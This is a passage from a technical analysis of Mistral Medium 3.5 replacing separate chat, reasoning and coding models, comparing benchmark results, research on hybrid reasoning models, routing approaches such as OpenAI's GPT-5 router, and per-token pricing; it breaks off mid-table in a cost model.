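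Devstral 2 ran without a thinking trace in these tests, so part of Medium 3.5's advantage may come from reasoning before each step. This benefits developers who can accept longer outputs, but not those who need outputs as short as Devstral 2's.

### Direct answers and Medium 3.1

Medium 3.1 scored far below Medium 3.5 in Artificial Analysis' results (Medium 3.1's are as republished by Design for Online). But Medium 3.5 reasoned before answering, while Medium 3.1 answered directly.

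Reasoning alone could account for nearly all of Medium 3.5's 16-point lead over Medium 3.1 on GPQA Diamond. Magistral, a reasoning model from the same family as Medium 3.1, scored 73.9% on that test, 15 points above Medium 3.1's 58.8%. With reasoning set to "none", Medium 3.5 might score close to Medium 3.1.

That score would be the one to compare, but Artificial Analysis currently lists Medium 3.5 only once, while it lists Small 4 separately with and without reasoning. It isn't safe to assume that the direct mode improved too, because Small 4's direct mode did worse than its predecessor on a customer-service test.

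The tests also leave out much of what people want from a chat assistant. A user who asks for help with a difficult email cares about tone, length and tact, which Mistral had tried to improve in Medium 3.1. Comparing the two models on these qualities would need people to read answers from both, without knowing which is which, and pick the better one. Neither the launch post nor the model card describes such a comparison.

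Outsiders now have little chance of making up for this, because Medium 3.1's weights are closed and its planned removal date has passed. Anyone with enough hardware can still use Devstral 2's published weights to repeat the coding comparison.

Despite its title, Vals AI's *Mistral Medium 3.1 (05/2025)* (2025) reports results for Medium 3, so it doesn't help compare Medium 3.5 with Medium 3.1. The tests date from May 2025, three months before Medium 3.1 came out.

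Vals AI reported one clear regression, on a legal test called Case Law, where Medium 3.5 scored 44.2% and Mistral Large 3 scored 61.4%. Large 3 is a much bigger model and wasn't one of the three that Medium 3.5 replaced, so this doesn't show that merging reduced legal ability, but the newer model isn't necessarily better for a law firm's work. On the other tests that Vals AI highlighted, including finance and command-line tasks, Medium 3.5 beat Large 3 by 13 to 29 points.

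### One index, several versions

Artificial Analysis kept replacing the tests in its overall Intelligence Index with harder ones during 2026, which can make Medium 3.5 look as if it got worse over the year.

| Model | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium 3.1 | 21.3 | – | – |
| Magistral Medium 1.2 | 27.1 | – | 12 (estimate) |
| Devstral 2 | – | 15.5 | 9 |
| Medium 3.5, "high" | 39.2 | 30 | 14 |

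The scores of 30 and 14 come from Artificial Analysis' *Mistral Medium 3.5とo3* and *Mistral Medium 3.5 vs. Gemini 3 Flash Preview (Reasoning)*, which both name the version. The older models' scores of 9 and 12 come from Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de Devstral 2* and *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de Magistral Medium 1.2*. Neither page gives a version number, so the column for these scores is inferred from the dates and the tests listed. Devstral 2's score of 15.5 and the whole first column are inferred the same way.

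Medium 3.5 leads in every column, but its lead over Magistral shrinks from 12 points to 2. Much of the shrinkage is probably a floor effect, in which tests are so hard that weak and middling models all score near zero. For example, Medium 3.5 and Devstral 2 both scored 0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and they scored 6% and 3% on AutomationBench, a test of office software tasks. The earlier versions are better for comparing these models because the tests were hard enough to separate them, but not so hard that they all scored near zero.

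By December, the index had reached version 5.0.2, on which Medium 3.5 scored 5. By then, Artificial Analysis' list of Mistral's models no longer included any of the three that Medium 3.5 had replaced.

Medium 3.5 scored five points higher than Devstral 2 on version 4.3 of the index, but it also generated nearly six times as much text (101 million tokens, compared with 18 million). At list prices of $7.50 and $2 per million output tokens, the output cost about $758 for Medium 3.5 and $36 for Devstral 2, a 21-fold difference.

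Reasoning accounts for only part of the difference. Medium 3.5 averaged 26,000 output tokens per task, of which 14,000 were reasoning and 12,000 were answers, code and tool calls. With reasoning turned off, its outputs may still be longer than Devstral 2's, but Artificial Analysis has not published measurements of that mode.

### The faulty settings file

Some early tests probably underrated Medium 3.5 on long inputs because its settings file for Transformers, a widely used software library for running models, had a wrong entry. Mistral AI says the error also affected GGUF copies made before it was corrected. GGUF is a file format popular with people who run models on their own computers, usually in compressed form.

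A GGUF file contains its own copy of the settings, so correcting the original file doesn't fix GGUF files already made from it. Users have to download or create a new one, and outdated files can stay in use long after the correction.

The error especially affects coding agents, whose prompts grow as they work. An agent could do well for the first few steps and then lose track of the project, and a tester might wrongly conclude that merging had weakened Devstral's coding ability. A test with short prompts would probably have missed the error.

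Mistral hasn't said how much the error reduced performance, so results from local copies in the first days after release are hard to correct. Anyone who relies on those results for long documents or long coding sessions should repeat the test. A useful test report would give the download date and the software that ran the model.

Vals AI ran its tests through Mistral's API, so the faulty download shouldn't have affected them. Artificial Analysis' score for Medium 3.5 on long documents later rose from 61% to 69%, but the company had also switched to a new version of the test, so the rise isn't evidence that the fault was fixed.

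### What else changed between the models

A customer choosing between Medium 3.5 and Devstral 2 only needs to know which one works better. No published test of Medium 3.5 shows whether merging itself helped or hurt, because Mistral changed several other things at the same time.

Any improvement could come partly from newer training data rather than from the merger. Medium 3.5 came out nearly five months after Devstral 2 and more than eight months after Medium 3.1, so Mistral had time to collect better examples and improve its methods. A new specialist model might have gained just as much from them. Newer data can also contain solutions to public test problems, which would raise a score without making the model more capable. There is no evidence that this happened with Medium 3.5, but Mistral hasn't disclosed enough about its data to rule it out.

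Size matters less in the coding comparison with Devstral 2, because Medium 3.5 has only 4% more parameters and both models are dense. Mistral never disclosed the sizes of Medium 3.1 and Magistral Medium. If Medium 3.5 is much larger than those two, it might have done better than them even without merging.

It's also unclear whether Medium 3.5 began from the same base model as its predecessors. A better base would raise chat, reasoning and coding results together, which could look like a benefit of merging.

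The new image encoder complicates comparisons on image tasks. If Medium 3.5 reads a chart better than Magistral did, the encoder may be the reason. The encoder has little direct effect on text-only tests such as SWE-bench Verified, although training with images could have changed the language model's weights.

The scaffold may have changed too. In Microsoft Azure's catalogue, Mistral AI describes Medium 3.5 as suitable for Vibe's code scaffold. Mistral launched Vibe with Devstral 2 and kept developing it, so if the company used Vibe for both SWE-bench scores, Medium 3.5 may have run on a better version. Judging by the gap between Mistral's and Vals AI's scores, such a change could add several points.

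### An experiment that would isolate merging

To measure the effect of merging, a developer would train one copy of a base model on fixed sets of chat, reasoning and coding data, and each of three other copies on a different one of those sets.

"The same training budget" can mean two things here, so the experiment needs two groups of specialists. With illustrative numbers, it might look like this:

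| Group | Models | GPU hours per model | GPU hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged model | 1 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Specialists with the same total budget | 3 | 30,000 | 90,000 |
| Specialists with the same budget each | 3 | 90,000 | 270,000 |

If the merged model matched even the specialists with 90,000 hours each, merging would have saved two-thirds of the computation without reducing quality. If it beat the 30,000-hour specialists but lost to the 90,000-hour ones, merging would be a good use of a limited budget, though a richer company could do better with separate models. If it lost to both, training on some jobs would be making the model worse at others.

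The first outcome is plausible. In the Magistral experiments, training on math alone also improved programming, so a merged model might learn something useful for one job from another job's data.

For a fair comparison, the developer would have to test every model with the same scaffold and output limit, and test the merged model both with and without reasoning. The developer should compare its direct answers with the chat specialist's and, if it may reason while coding, let the coding specialist reason too. Otherwise the experiment would measure the value of reasoning, as most comparisons with Devstral 2 partly do.

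It would also need more problems. When two independent scores are near 77%, a 2-point difference equals two standard errors only if the test has about 3,500 problems, seven times as many as SWE-bench Verified. Comparing the models problem by problem would lower that number. The developer should also repeat the training with different random starting conditions, since two runs of the same recipe can produce somewhat different models.

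Mistral has the base model, data and hardware for such an experiment. Outsiders could run one on a different base model, but they can't repeat Medium 3.5's training without its data and recipe.

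## What have other laboratories found when they joined chat and reasoning?

Anthropic put direct answers and long reasoning into one model, which researchers call a hybrid, before Mistral did. It released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, more than three months before the first Magistral. Users could choose between an ordinary answer and "extended thinking", and developers could limit the length of the thinking.

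Anthropic compared its model to a person, who uses one brain for both quick replies and deep reflection, and argued that every leading model should be able to reason. It also said that a single model would be smoother to use. Neither argument shows whether training a model for both modes lowers its quality. Alibaba's and DeepSeek's experience and several controlled experiments provide more evidence on that question.

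### Alibaba joins the modes, then separates them

Alibaba released Qwen3 in April 2025, with a thinking mode that users could switch on or off. Alibaba's Qwen team reported that with thinking on, Qwen3 beat the company's earlier reasoning model, QwQ, and with thinking off, it beat the Qwen2.5 instruct models. But in the 32-billion-parameter version, the later training stages lowered scores on the hardest math and programming tests by two to three points.

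In July, the team gave up the hybrid design. After talking with users, it decided to train instruct and thinking models separately "so we can get the best quality possible", according to the announcement VentureBeat quoted. VentureBeat also reported that the team released a separate coding model, Qwen3-Coder. Alibaba then had separate lines for chat, reasoning and coding, as Mistral did.

The scores for the largest model's thinking mode did rise. The percentages below come from Unsloth's *Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507*, a copy of Alibaba's model card.

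| Test | Hybrid, thinking on (April) | Separate thinking model (July) |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 71.1 | 81.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 82.8 | 84.4 |
| MMLU-Redux (many subjects) | 92.7 | 93.8 |

Besides separating chat from reasoning, Qwen spent three more months improving the model's reasoning, and the new version also thinks for longer. Either the extra training or the longer thinking could explain the ten-point gain on GPQA. To isolate the effect of the split, Alibaba would have had to give a hybrid model the same extra training.

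The best before-and-after figures for direct answers come from a much smaller model. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 hybrid with thinking off and the separate instruct model that Alibaba later derived from it. The table shows accuracy, with the average answer length in tokens in brackets.

| Test | Hybrid, thinking off | Separate instruct model |
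|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition math) | 23.3% (12,506) | 63.3% (9,932) |
| MATH-500 (math) | 82.6% (1,583) | 94.5% (1,813) |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 47.0% (2,679) | 42.3% (445) |
| MMLU-STEM (science and math) | 86.0% (484) | 87.5% (296) |

Alibaba's instruct model gained 40 points on competition math but lost almost five on GPQA Diamond, where its answers were a sixth as long. Alibaba had removed the switch between thinking and non-thinking modes, but the instruct model, which has no thinking mode, still reasoned at length on hard problems. It wrote nearly 10,000 tokens per competition problem and used words such as "wait" about twice in each answer.

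Junyang Lin, who formerly led the Qwen team, explained the decision in the March 2026 essay *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking*. Lin considered the hybrid the right idea and blamed the difficulty on the training data. Companies that use an instruct model to label documents or fill in templates want short, predictable and cheap answers, while training rewards a thinking model for using more tokens and exploring alternatives. Without carefully selected examples, Lin wrote, the thinking becomes bloated and indecisive, and the direct answers become less reliable and more expensive. Lin admitted that the team "did not get everything right" in balancing the merger with improving the quality and diversity of its post-training data.

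Lin also gave a commercial reason for the split. Many customers still wanted a cheap instruct model for large batches of routine work, and a second mode had no obvious benefit for them. Alibaba's split is therefore evidence that joining the modes well was difficult in 2025, but not that a joined model must be worse.

### DeepSeek joins V3 and R1

DeepSeek did the opposite a month later. On 21 August 2025, it replaced its chat model, V3, and its reasoning model, R1, with V3.1. Developers could keep using the old API names, which now pointed to V3.1's two modes. In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) advertised faster thinking and stronger agent skills, but did not attribute these improvements to joining the modes.

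DeepSeek also published scores for V3.1 beside those of the models it replaced. The table shows percentages.

| Test | V3 | V3.1, direct | R1 | V3.1, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 81.2 | 83.7 | 85.0 | 84.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.4 | 74.9 | 81.0 | 80.1 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | – | 17.7 | 15.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 43.0 | 56.4 | 73.3 | 74.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 59.4 | 66.3 | 91.4 | 93.1 |
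| AIME 2025 | 51.3 | 49.8 | 87.5 | 88.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 45.4 | 66.0 | 44.6 | – |

With thinking on, V3.1 was slightly behind R1 on science and general knowledge and slightly ahead on math and programming. DeepSeek said V3.1's answers were comparable in quality and came faster. In direct mode, V3.1 beat V3 on every test in the table except AIME 2025, where it scored 1.5 points lower, a difference of less than one of the 30 problems.

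DeepSeek's V3.1 is the closest precedent for Mistral's merger, because it replaced two models that people were already using. It shows that a large hybrid can match its separate predecessors, but it isn't evidence that the hybrid beats new specialists, because DeepSeek had also trained V3.1's base model on 840 billion more tokens to improve its handling of long documents. DeepSeek kept the hybrid design in V3.2.

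### Alibaba joins the modes again

Alibaba later recombined chat and reasoning in its Qwen3.5 series, which began in February 2026. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, Qwen3.5 thinks by default and lacks the commands that Qwen3 users could type to change modes. Developers can still turn thinking off. *Beyond Correctness* (2026), a benchmark for models that accept images, includes results for Qwen3.5 and Qwen3.7 models in both modes.

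By November, Alibaba had let developers control how much its model reasons. Mynavi News' *Alibaba、次世代AI「Qwen4-Max」をプレビュー公開。100万トークンもの大きな入力コンテキスト長に対応* (2026) reports that the Qwen4-Max preview reasons by default and that developers adjust the strength with `reasoning_effort`, the same parameter name Mistral uses. Singh's *Alibaba says Qwen4-Max cuts task costs by 60%, boosts cyber safeguards* (2026) reports that the finished model uses 35% fewer tokens at high effort than Qwen3.8-Max.

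In Alibaba Cloud's results, Qwen3.5 scored 87.8% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 85.7% for the earlier Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The two have different base models, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of joining the modes. Alibaba's July 2025 decision to drop hybrids is incomplete as evidence against them, because the company went back to them within seven months.

Lin wrote that merging chat and reasoning successfully requires a smooth range of reasoning effort, and ideally a model that sets the right amount itself. Qwen4-Max's adjustable setting is closer to a smooth range than Medium 3.5's choice of "none" or "high".

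### Why training for one mode could help or hurt the other

One argument for joining the modes is that they need mostly the same skills. A model must understand an algebra question and know the relevant rules whether it writes 50 tokens or 5,000. Training on long solutions could strengthen that shared knowledge and so improve direct answers too. *TACLer* (2026), which trains models in both modes by reinforcement learning, adds that a model can learn to compress its improved reasoning into shorter answers. A model trained only without thinking may instead write more steps in its answer to make up for the missing reasoning trace.

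The argument against combining chat and reasoning in one model is that the two modes need opposite habits. After a doubtful step, a model in thinking mode should often write "wait" and check its work, while a model in direct mode should already have finished. Both modes use the same weights, so a training update that encourages one habit may also encourage it in the wrong mode.

Both effects follow from one approximation. Let $L_N$ be the model's error on direct-answer examples. Let $g_N$ be its gradient, a list showing how quickly that error rises as each weight increases, and let $g_T$ be the same list for thinking examples. A small training step of size $\eta$ on thinking examples changes the direct-answer error by about:

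$$\Delta L_N\approx-\eta\,(g_N\cdot g_T)$$

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose a model has two weights and $g_T=(3,1)$. If $g_N=(2,-1)$, the product is 6 − 1 = 5, so training on thinking also reduces the direct-answer error. If $g_N=(1,-5)$, the product is 3 − 5 = −2, so the same step increases that error. The sign can differ between tasks and change during training, so one model can show both transfer and interference.

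### Does reasoning leak into direct answers?

In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on 80,000 math examples each. One learned only from long reasoning traces, one only from direct answers, and one from a 5:4 mixture of both. The table gives accuracy and, in brackets, average length in tokens.

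| Test and mode | Trained for that mode only | Trained for both |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, thinking | 86.7% (4,341) | 86.1% (4,539) |
| MATH-500, direct | 53.1% (430) | 77.4% (2,971) |
| AIME 2024, thinking | 33.3% (12,325) | 29.3% (12,615) |
| AIME 2024, direct | 2.3% (583) | 5.0% (854) |

The hybrid's thinking mode lost almost nothing on MATH-500 and four points on AIME 2024, which is about one problem out of 30. This is a good result, because only about 44,000 of the hybrid's examples contained thinking traces, compared with 80,000 for the thinking specialist.

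In direct mode, the hybrid's answers on MATH-500 became much more accurate but also seven times as long. They used words such as "wait" and "hmm" about 61% as often as its thinking-mode answers did. The hybrid had learned to reason in answers that were supposed to be direct, which the researchers call leakage. Users who care only about accuracy might welcome this, but it would be a drawback for a company that chose direct mode to save time and money.

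Wang and Yang's team also found leakage in released models. With thinking off, Qwen3-8B averaged 4,062 tokens on AIME 2024, compared with 1,729 for the older Qwen2.5 instruct model. Another language model, used as a judge, detected visible reasoning in 92% to 100% of the direct answers from three Qwen3 models. That measure is probably too strict, because the sample prompt in the paper includes the instruction to "reason step by step", so the user had asked for at least some of the visible reasoning.

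The reflective words are a clearer sign than length, and they were rare in the released models' direct answers. In the 2026 tests by Wang and colleagues, Qwen3-4B used 0.04 of them per direct answer on MATH-500 and 16.7 with thinking on. Length probably depends a lot on test conditions such as the output limit, since the same model averaged 4,636 tokens per direct answer on AIME 2024 in the 2025 study and 12,506 in the 2026 one.

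### Does sharing the weights cause the leakage?

*Path-Lock Expert* tests the interference argument more directly. Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes the result. The team gave every layer two feed-forward blocks, one for thinking and one for direct answers, and shared the rest between the modes. A marker in the prompt selected the block, so training examples for one mode could no longer change the other mode's block.

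They trained this design and an ordinary hybrid from the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 instruct model, on the same 54,000 examples. In direct mode, the split version's answers on AIME 2024 were less than half as long as the ordinary hybrid's (4,101 tokens instead of 8,665), and its accuracy was higher, at 44.7% compared with 35.3%. It used 0.35 reflective words per answer, compared with 6.0 for the ordinary hybrid. With thinking on, both models scored about 60%.

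This is good evidence that sharing feed-forward weights causes some of the leakage. On MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and MMLU-STEM, the split version's direct answers were shorter but no more accurate. In another experiment, with Llama-3.1-8B, splitting the blocks raised direct accuracy on MATH-500 from 47.2% to 56.0% but lowered thinking accuracy from 68.6% to 66.4%.

The split model also stores about 67% more parameters, although it uses no more of them per token. The team checked that the extra blocks changed nothing before training, but the blocks could still have increased the model's capacity to learn during training. Some leakage remained even with separate blocks, and there was more when the starting model already tended to reason. The shared attention weights may have carried that tendency over.

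### Does either mode lose accuracy?

The same researchers tested versions of Qwen3-4B on MMLU, a set of 14,042 questions covering 57 subjects. The lengths are averages for direct answers.

| Version | Direct accuracy | Direct length | Thinking accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate single-mode models | 46.2% | 268 tokens | 75.2% |
| Ordinary hybrid | 57.1% | 1,548 tokens | 76.9% |
| Hybrid with split blocks | 73.4% | 164 tokens | 77.3% |
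| Alibaba's released hybrid | 75.1% | 583 tokens | 79.8% |

The ordinary hybrid beat the single-mode models in both modes. With so many questions, even its 1.7-point lead in thinking mode is more than three standard errors, although that doesn't account for variation between training runs. Its larger lead in direct mode came with answers almost six times as long, so leakage could explain much of it.

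Another of the team's experiments, in which direct answers were nearly equal in length, supports that explanation. The team trained single-mode specialists and a split-block hybrid from the same unspecialised base model. Their direct-mode accuracy on MATH-500 was also nearly equal, with the specialist scoring 64.3% at 358 tokens per answer and the hybrid 64.5% at 368. With thinking on, the specialist scored 80.5% and the hybrid 82.4%. But the experiment didn't include an ordinary hybrid, so it can't show whether a model that shares all its weights, like Medium 3.5, would do equally well.

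Alibaba's own hybrid beat every version that the researchers trained. Their short extra training probably damaged some of the general knowledge that Alibaba's much longer process had built up, so the single-mode models' low direct scores may not be typical of a commercial instruct model.

### Which data mixtures and training orders help?

In their 2025 study, Wang and colleagues varied the training data for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using between 20,000 and 140,000 math examples. Four changes made direct answers shorter, with little effect on accuracy in most of the tests:

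- **More examples.** With 140,000, the Qwen model's direct answers on MATH-500 averaged 776 tokens, close to the original instruct model's 609.
- **Different questions for each mode.** This worked slightly better than giving the model both a long and a short answer to the same question.
- **A moderately larger share of direct answers.** The models picked up the thinking mode easily but needed more examples to learn to be brief.
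- **Thinking first, then both modes.** With 20,000 examples, this order reduced direct answers on MATH-500 from 2,214 tokens to 870, compared with mixing everything from the start.

The last result fits the order Alibaba used for Qwen3. The researchers suggest that a model that can already reason only has to learn when to do it, but they did not test this explanation separately.

They then combined the larger data set with the two-stage order. Direct answers on MATH-500 shrank from 1,086 tokens to 586 and remained about 63% accurate. On MMLU-STEM, however, length fell from 2,014 tokens to 957 and accuracy fell from 81.0% to 60.6%. Removing leaked reasoning can therefore lower accuracy, and a developer who reports only one of these tests could mislead readers about the trade-off.

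In *Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models*, Cao, Zhang and Bloem (2026) looked for losses in the thinking mode's performance. They trained Qwen3-4B on 1,500 long solutions and between 375 and 6,000 short ones, using seven ratios in three orders, with three runs each. They tested the resulting models on 375 easy problems and 375 olympiad-level ones.

Thinking accuracy averaged 22.4% with four long solutions for every short one and 19.9% with the ratio reversed, a difference of about nine problems. Across all the combinations, thinking accuracy tended to be lower when direct accuracy was higher. The correlation was −0.58, which accounts for about a third of the variation.

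Mixing the examples throughout gave the best average accuracy, which seems to contradict the advice to train on thinking first. But mixing led by only 0.6 points in thinking mode and 0.8 in direct mode, or two to three problems. Thinking first gave the shortest direct answers, at 280 compared with 287 for mixing, which matches the other study's finding on length. Cao and colleagues also started with a model that Alibaba had already trained in both modes, and they used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Their results are therefore more informative about adjusting an existing hybrid than about building one.

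Another option is to train two specialists, one for direct answers and one for thinking, and average their weights. Wang and Yang's team tried this in 2026 and got a model that reasoned at medium length, with no way to switch the reasoning on or off. On AIME 2024, it scored 9.3% with 4,062 tokens per answer, while the direct specialist scored 4.7% with 941 and the thinking specialist scored 22.0% with 28,895.

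*A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a way to avoid this problem. A.X K1's developers averaged an instruct model and a reasoning model, then trained the result on direct and thinking answers to the same prompts. They report fewer format errors and flexible switching between the two kinds of answer, without a loss of performance. If Mistral averaged specialist models to make Medium 3.5, it probably needed a similar stage to teach the model its reasoning setting.

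The exact figures from these experiments are unlikely to apply to Medium 3.5. The trained models had between 4 and 14 billion parameters, several dated from 2024, and most of the training was imitation of math and science solutions. Commercial developers use far more varied data and add reinforcement learning, which made Qwen3's mode switch much more reliable. In independent tests, Mistral Small 4 wrote thirteen times as much text with reasoning on as with it off, which suggests that its modes were well separated. Developers of large models still have to check both the length and the accuracy of direct answers, because a good result on one can hide a problem with the other.

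### Does coding-agent training get in the way?

None of these controlled experiments included training for coding agents, the third job that Mistral merged. The best available evidence on that comes from DeepSeek V3.1. It scored more than 20 points higher than V3 on SWE-bench Verified, and 31.3% compared with V3's 13.3% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. Its direct answers also improved on nearly all the general tests. Large gains in agentic coding were therefore compatible with better chat and reasoning scores, although the additional base training may have hidden some interference between these skills.

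At DeepSeek, too, strong reasoning didn't automatically make a model a good agent. R1 was far ahead of V3 in math but slightly behind it on SWE-bench Verified, and R1 scored only 5.7% on Terminal-Bench. V3.1 needed training in tool use as well. Even then, DeepSeek supported general tool calls only in direct mode, with a separate format for web searches in thinking mode. Mistral went further with Medium 3.5, recommending full reasoning for agentic coding.

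Qwen3's last training stage is lesser evidence on the other side. It improved tool use but slightly lowered programming scores, though it included too many kinds of task to show that agent training caused the loss.

Leakage could do more harm in an agent than in a chat. An agent that writes 200 unnecessary tokens at each of 100 simple steps adds 20,000 tokens to its history, and has to process them again as it continues. Lin argued that a model's thinking should suit its work, so in coding it should help the model find the right files, plan changes and recover from errors. On that view, agent training can improve a model's reasoning by teaching it when to stop thinking and run the tests.

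## What changes when one model replaces a router and several specialists?

A company that offers separate models for chat, coding and reasoning has to match each request to a model. A merged model removes that step, but someone still has to decide how much the model should reason before it answers. On Medium 3.5, the wrong decision can make a chat reply almost eight times as expensive.

### Four ways to route a request

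The simplest way to choose among specialist models is to let the user do it. Mistral's products mostly worked this way before April 2026. People opened Le Chat to talk to Medium 3.1, turned on Think mode for Magistral, or started Vibe to work with Devstral 2. This needs no extra software, but users have to know what each model is good at.

A second way is to write fixed rules. Aalborg University's *Models and Pricing*, a guide to Mistral's models, recommends Small 4 for simple extraction and classification, Large 3 for nuanced writing, Magistral Medium 1.2 for step-by-step math or logic, and Codestral or Devstral 2 for code. A programmer could turn these recommendations into a few lines of software. The rules would take little compute and be predictable, but many requests fit more than one rule. For example, "Why does this loop never end?" is about code, but a chat model can usually answer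 it.

A company can also train a classifier, a small model that reads each request and estimates which larger model it needs. Suppose the classifier gives an 80% chance that the cheap model will answer well enough. The request goes to the cheap model if the company has set the threshold at 70%, but to the expensive one if the threshold is 90%. Raising the threshold sends more requests to the expensive model, which improves the answers but costs more.

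In a cascade, the cheap model always answers first. A scoring program checks the answer and calls the expensive model only if the score is too low. If the cheap model costs $c_1$ per request, the expensive one costs $c_2$, and the scorer accepts a share $a$ of the cheap answers, the average cost is:

$$C=c_1+(1-a)\,c_2$$

This is less than $c_2$ whenever $a$ is greater than $c_1/c_2$. If the cheap model costs a tenth as much, the cascade saves money once it accepts more than 10% of the cheap answers, leaving aside the cost of the scorer. But when the cascade rejects a cheap answer, the user has to wait for both models.

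### How much routing can save

*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) collects the results that several teams reported for their own routers:

| System | Method | Reported saving | Reported quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrugalGPT | Cascade | Up to 98% | Matched GPT-4 at a fifth of its cost in one case study |
| RouteLLM | Classifier trained on people's preferences | About 3.7 times cheaper on MT-Bench, a conversation test | About 95% of GPT-4's score on MT-Bench, 87% on grade-school math |
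| BEST-Route | Chooses a model and how many answers to sample from it | Up to 60% | 0.8% lower, or 1.6% lower on unfamiliar requests |

Each team chose its own balance of cost and quality, so their savings aren't comparable. Routers also save the most when prices differ widely, as they did between GPT-4 and the small models of its time. Medium 3.1 and Devstral 2 had the same list price, so routing between them could improve the answer but couldn't lower the price per token.

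*The Capability Frontier* (2026) estimates the most that routing could achieve, using an ideal router that always sends a request to the model that will do best on it. On average, this router would make 54% fewer errors than the best single model. If the single model got 20 answers in 100 wrong, the router would get about 9 wrong. Alternatively, the router could match the single model's quality at 85% lower cost.

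This means that models often fail on different requests, which is a strong argument against relying on one. But a real router can only predict which model will answer correctly, and how many tokens it will write and therefore what the answer will cost. The 54% and 85% are therefore upper limits. *When LLM Routers Overpay* (2026) examines one common error, choosing the strong model when a cheaper one would have been good enough. The models in such studies also usually come from several companies, so their strengths may differ more than those of three Mistral models with a common history.

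### OpenAI's router for GPT-5

The best-known public test of routing began in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5 in ChatGPT with an automatic router. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, the router chose between reasoning and non-reasoning models based on the type and complexity of the request, the tools it required and any explicit instruction, such as "think hard". It also learned from users' behavior. When people reached their usage limits, it sent their requests to smaller "mini" versions.

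Many users disliked it. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI soon brought back an older model, GPT-4o, for paying users and said it had fixed faulty routing. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois who studies routing, told Fortune he believed the router sometimes sent parts of one query to different models, though he couldn't confirm it. OpenAI also let users choose between "Auto", "Fast" and "Thinking" modes. The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes* quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as expecting most people to want Auto.

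Four months later, OpenAI removed the router for free users and those on its cheapest subscription. They got GPT-5.2 Instant, the fastest and cheapest model in its series, unless they chose a reasoning model themselves. Plus and Pro subscribers kept the router. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) gives two reasons: reasoning models were expensive to run, and daily use fell because people preferred fast answers to better ones. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* argues that OpenAI should have taught its users why slower answers can be better.

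The router had raised the share of free users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7%. Since so few had chosen reasoning themselves, whoever sets the default largely decides how much reasoning happens. The increase was also expensive. If 1% of requests went to a reasoning model before and 7% afterwards, and reasoning makes an output 11 times as long, as in the earlier example of a 4,000-token trace, total output would grow by about 55%. The figures don't show whether the additional reasoning produced better answers.

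Some of OpenAI's trouble came from having several models, so tone and ability could change from one message to the next. But OpenAI withdrew the router because of waiting times and cost, and a merged model that reasoned on the same requests would have had the same problems.

### The choice of effort remains

With Medium 3.5, a developer has to decide whether to set `reasoning_effort` to "none" or "high" for a request, rather than whether the request is chat, code or math. Medium 3.5 doesn't make this choice itself, but any method of routing can. A user can press a button, or a programmer can write a rule that uses "high" in the coding tool and "none" in the help window. A classifier can estimate how hard each request is, and a cascade can try "none" first and repeat the request with "high" if the answer fails a check.

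Choosing the wrong effort setting is usually a milder mistake than choosing the wrong model. A software task routed to Magistral went to a model that Mistral hadn't trained as a coding agent. Medium 3.5 uses the same weights at either setting, so it always has the same training in using tools. But the setting can still matter a great deal. Mistral Small 4, which has the same two settings, scored 41% on a customer-service test with reasoning on and 18% with it off.

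Customers still have to choose between models, though now mainly by price. Mistral AI's *Pricing* recommends Medium for most tasks and for coding, and Small for projects where cost matters.

### What Mistral's customers paid

These are the list prices in dollars per million tokens. Mistral AI published the price of Medium 3.1 in its documentation and the price of Devstral 2 in that model's release post. Aalborg University's guide and There's AI For That's *Magistral Medium* give the same price for Magistral Medium.

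| Model | Input | Output | Price of Medium 3.5 in comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium 3.1 | $0.40 | $2.00 | 3.75 times as high |
| Devstral 2 | $0.40 | $2.00 | 3.75 times as high |
| Magistral Medium 1.2 | $2.00 | $5.00 | Input 25% lower, output 50% higher |
| Medium 3.5 | $1.50 | $7.50 | – |

Customers of Medium 3.1 and Devstral 2 therefore pay 3.75 times as much for the same number of tokens, whatever their mix of input and output. Devstral 2 was free until 27 January 2026. Former Magistral customers pay less only if they send more than five input tokens for each output token. Reasoning traces count as output, so customers who ask short, hard questions pay more. A customer who sends a 30,000-token document and gets back 4,400 tokens of reasoning and answer saves about 5%.

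Most customers have a mixture of work, so a fair comparison needs a cost model. With a router and specialists, the average cost of a request is:

$$C_{\text{router}}=r+\sum_j s_j c_j+m\,w$$

Here $r$ is the cost of running the router, $s_j$ is the share of requests that belong to job $j$, and $c_j$ is what such a request costs on the right specialist. The last term covers mistakes: $m$ is the share of requests that go to the wrong model, and $w$ is the average money wasted on each. With one merged model, the formula is:

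$$C_{\text{one}}=s_{\text{none}}\,c_{\text{none}}+s_{\text{high}}\,c_{\text{high}}$$

Take a company whose requests are 70% chat, 20% coding and 10% reasoning. The token counts are illustrative:

| Job | Input | Answer | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 1,000 | 400 | None |
| Coding | 20,000 | 2,000 | None on Devstral 2, 2,000 on Medium 3.5 |
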